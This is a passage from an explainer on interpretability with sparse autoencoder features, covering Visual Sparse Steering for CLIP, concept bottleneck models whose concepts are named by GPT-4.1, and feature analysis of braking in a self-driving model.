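If activation size measured importance for classification, amplifying every active feature in proportion to its activation should help a classifier. Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Beyond Interpretability* with Visual Sparse Steering. They trained TopK autoencoders on CLIP's final class tokens, using unlabelled images. For each test image, the method multiplies all active features by the same factor γ, decodes the change, scales it by a strength λ and adds it to the original token. It then restores the token's original length.

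Chatzoudis and colleagues derive what this does to the token x before the last step:

x′ = x + α(x − b) + αε

Here α is λ(γ − 1), ε is the reconstruction error, and b is the autoencoder's learned centre, which is close to the average token. If α is 1 and the error is small, the token ends up twice as far from the average as before, which exaggerates whatever makes the image unusual.

The method improved CLIP's accuracy on all nine datasets tested when the autoencoder was trained on the same kind of images. But the equation shows that the individual features hardly matter, because moving the token away from the average directly, without an autoencoder, would make nearly the same edit. The improvement is therefore weak evidence that the most active features are the most important for classification.

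The researchers built a selective version to see what a better choice of features could achieve. For each test image, it finds the 50 most similar training images according to DINOv2 and divides them into a group that probably shares the image's class and a group that doesn't. It then steers towards the features that are more active in the first group. One variant forms the groups using CLIP's own predictions, and another uses the training images' true labels.

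The table shows one CLIP model's percentage accuracy on small photographs of 100 classes (CIFAR-100), bird species (CUB-200) and a reduced version of ImageNet. The rows marked "no autoencoder" average CLIP's vectors, instead of sparse features, over the same groups of neighbours.

| Method | CIFAR-100 | CUB-200 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP alone | 63.96 | 55.06 | 61.08 |
| All active features amplified | 68.08 | 56.14 | 62.92 |
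| Selected features, CLIP's predictions | 79.14 | 57.02 | 76.92 |
| No autoencoder, CLIP's predictions | 78.97 | 53.95 | 76.79 |
| Selected features, true labels | 85.40 | 61.91 | 81.55 |
| No autoencoder, true labels | 84.12 | 61.51 | 84.07 |

Chatzoudis and colleagues attribute the large difference between amplifying all features and amplifying only selected ones to what they call a gap between reconstruction and task saliency. An autoencoder learns features that help rebuild the token, which can include backgrounds, textures and poses that don't help identify the class. This agrees with the earlier distinction between a feature's activation and its alignment with the output.

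Much of the difference may come from something other than the sparse features. The neighbours bring in information from DINOv2 and sometimes from true labels, and the versions without an autoencoder get most of the same gain. Sparse features helped most clearly on birds when CLIP's predictions defined the groups. There, they raised accuracy by about 2 points, while the version without them lowered it by about 1.

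Amplification can also reduce accuracy when the autoencoder doesn't suit the images. With an autoencoder trained on the three datasets in the table, amplification lowered a smaller CLIP model's accuracy on aircraft from 24.87 to 18.57 per cent. The researchers prevented this drop by skipping amplification for any image that the autoencoder reconstructed badly. That ruled out nearly every aircraft image, and accuracy returned to 24.87 per cent.

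### Classifiers built from labelled features

Researchers can also use labels to build a classifier whose predictions people can interpret. A concept bottleneck model first scores an image for named concepts, such as "lattice crust", and then predicts the class from those scores alone. The designers usually choose the concepts in advance, and these may be useless for the task or impossible to learn from the images.

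De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, take the concepts from an existing classifier instead:

1. They train a sparse autoencoder on the classifier's activations, with a dictionary at most four times the size of the layer. They drop features that rarely fire, provided this hardly affects the classifier's performance.
2. GPT-4.1 names each remaining feature from ten images that activate it strongly and ten that don't activate it. Half of the inactive images are chosen to resemble the active ones. The prompt forbids class names, and the program merges names with nearly the same meaning.
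3. GPT-4.1 marks whether each concept is present in up to 1,000 images, half of which activate the feature.
4. They train a new layer to predict these marks from the original classifier's activations, and then a linear classifier to predict the class from the new layer's concept scores.

De Santis and colleagues don't use the features themselves as concept scores, although that would be simpler, because a feature's name is "only a hypothesis" and hard to confirm. If a feature named "lattice crust" also fires on wicker baskets, and a classifier is built on it, the classifier's explanation for a photograph of a basket would include "lattice crust". The new layer is trained on GPT-4.1's annotations of each image, so baskets should count as negative examples. This makes the name a better description of the new concept score, although the training data also includes GPT-4.1's mistakes.

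In the final linear classifier, a concept's contribution to a class is exactly its score multiplied by its weight for that class. The program first rescales the scores so that each concept has an average of zero and a standard deviation of one. For example, if "lattice crust" is two standard deviations above average on a photograph and its weight for "pie" is 0.6, it adds 1.2 to the score for "pie". "Indoor light" adds nothing when it is at its average level, even if the original feature always fires strongly.

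A remaining danger is information leakage, in which the concept scores carry information about the class that is unrelated to the concepts' names. De Santis and colleagues cite an earlier finding that bottleneck models with random words as concepts were about as accurate as models with meaningful ones. They limit leakage by restricting how many concepts contribute to each decision. With equal limits, their classifiers were consistently more accurate than earlier concept bottleneck models. But the explanations describe the new classifier, and the original one may reach the same answer for different reasons.

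### Visual response and braking in a driving model

In self-driving models, researchers can compare what a feature responds to with what it makes the vehicle do. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues, 2026) studies a model that plans a car's path from one front camera, the car's recent motion and the intended route. The model combines these inputs into a single vector, uses it to propose 50 paths, and picks the one with the best score. The researchers trained a TopK autoencoder with 384 features on that vector.

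They made two independent measurements for each feature. For the first, they used an image editor to turn a green traffic light red or add a stop sign or pedestrian, and recorded how much the feature's activation changed. For the second, they left the image unchanged, increased the feature's activation and measured how much harder the car would brake on the planned path.

Features that became more active after such an edit also tended to cause braking, but the relation was weak. Among the features that responded most to the edits, the two effects had the same direction in 61 per cent of cases, compared with about 50 per cent expected by chance. The correlation was 0.172, so a feature's response to the edit accounts for about 3 per cent of the variation in its effect on braking. Both figures combine the three kinds of edit. Stop signs were the rarest, with 46 edited images, compared with 193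 for traffic lights.

Some individual features had strong and consistent effects. Turning up feature 137 increased braking in every scene tested, by an average of 0.715 standard deviations. For most features, though, responding to a reason to stop is only weak evidence that the feature makes the car stop. Imperfect edits add to the uncertainty. In one failed example, the editor added a stop sign but also deleted parked cars.

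The features could still play a large part in the response to a red light despite the weak correlation, because a feature's contribution is the product of the two measurements, as with activation and alignment. The researchers could estimate it by multiplying each feature's change in activation by its effect on braking per unit of activation, then check whether the products add up to the extra braking after the edit.

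Gagvani and colleagues also used the features to improve the model's choice of path by training a small extra network to predict errors in the path scores. This reduced the average distance between the chosen and actual paths by 3.44 per cent. The network achieved 80 per cent of that improvement with the original vector instead of the sparse features, so most of the gain didn't depend on the autoencoder. The network also didn't use labels. All the tests used recorded drives, in which the model's decisions can't affect what the camera records next, so they don't show how a steered car would behave on the road.
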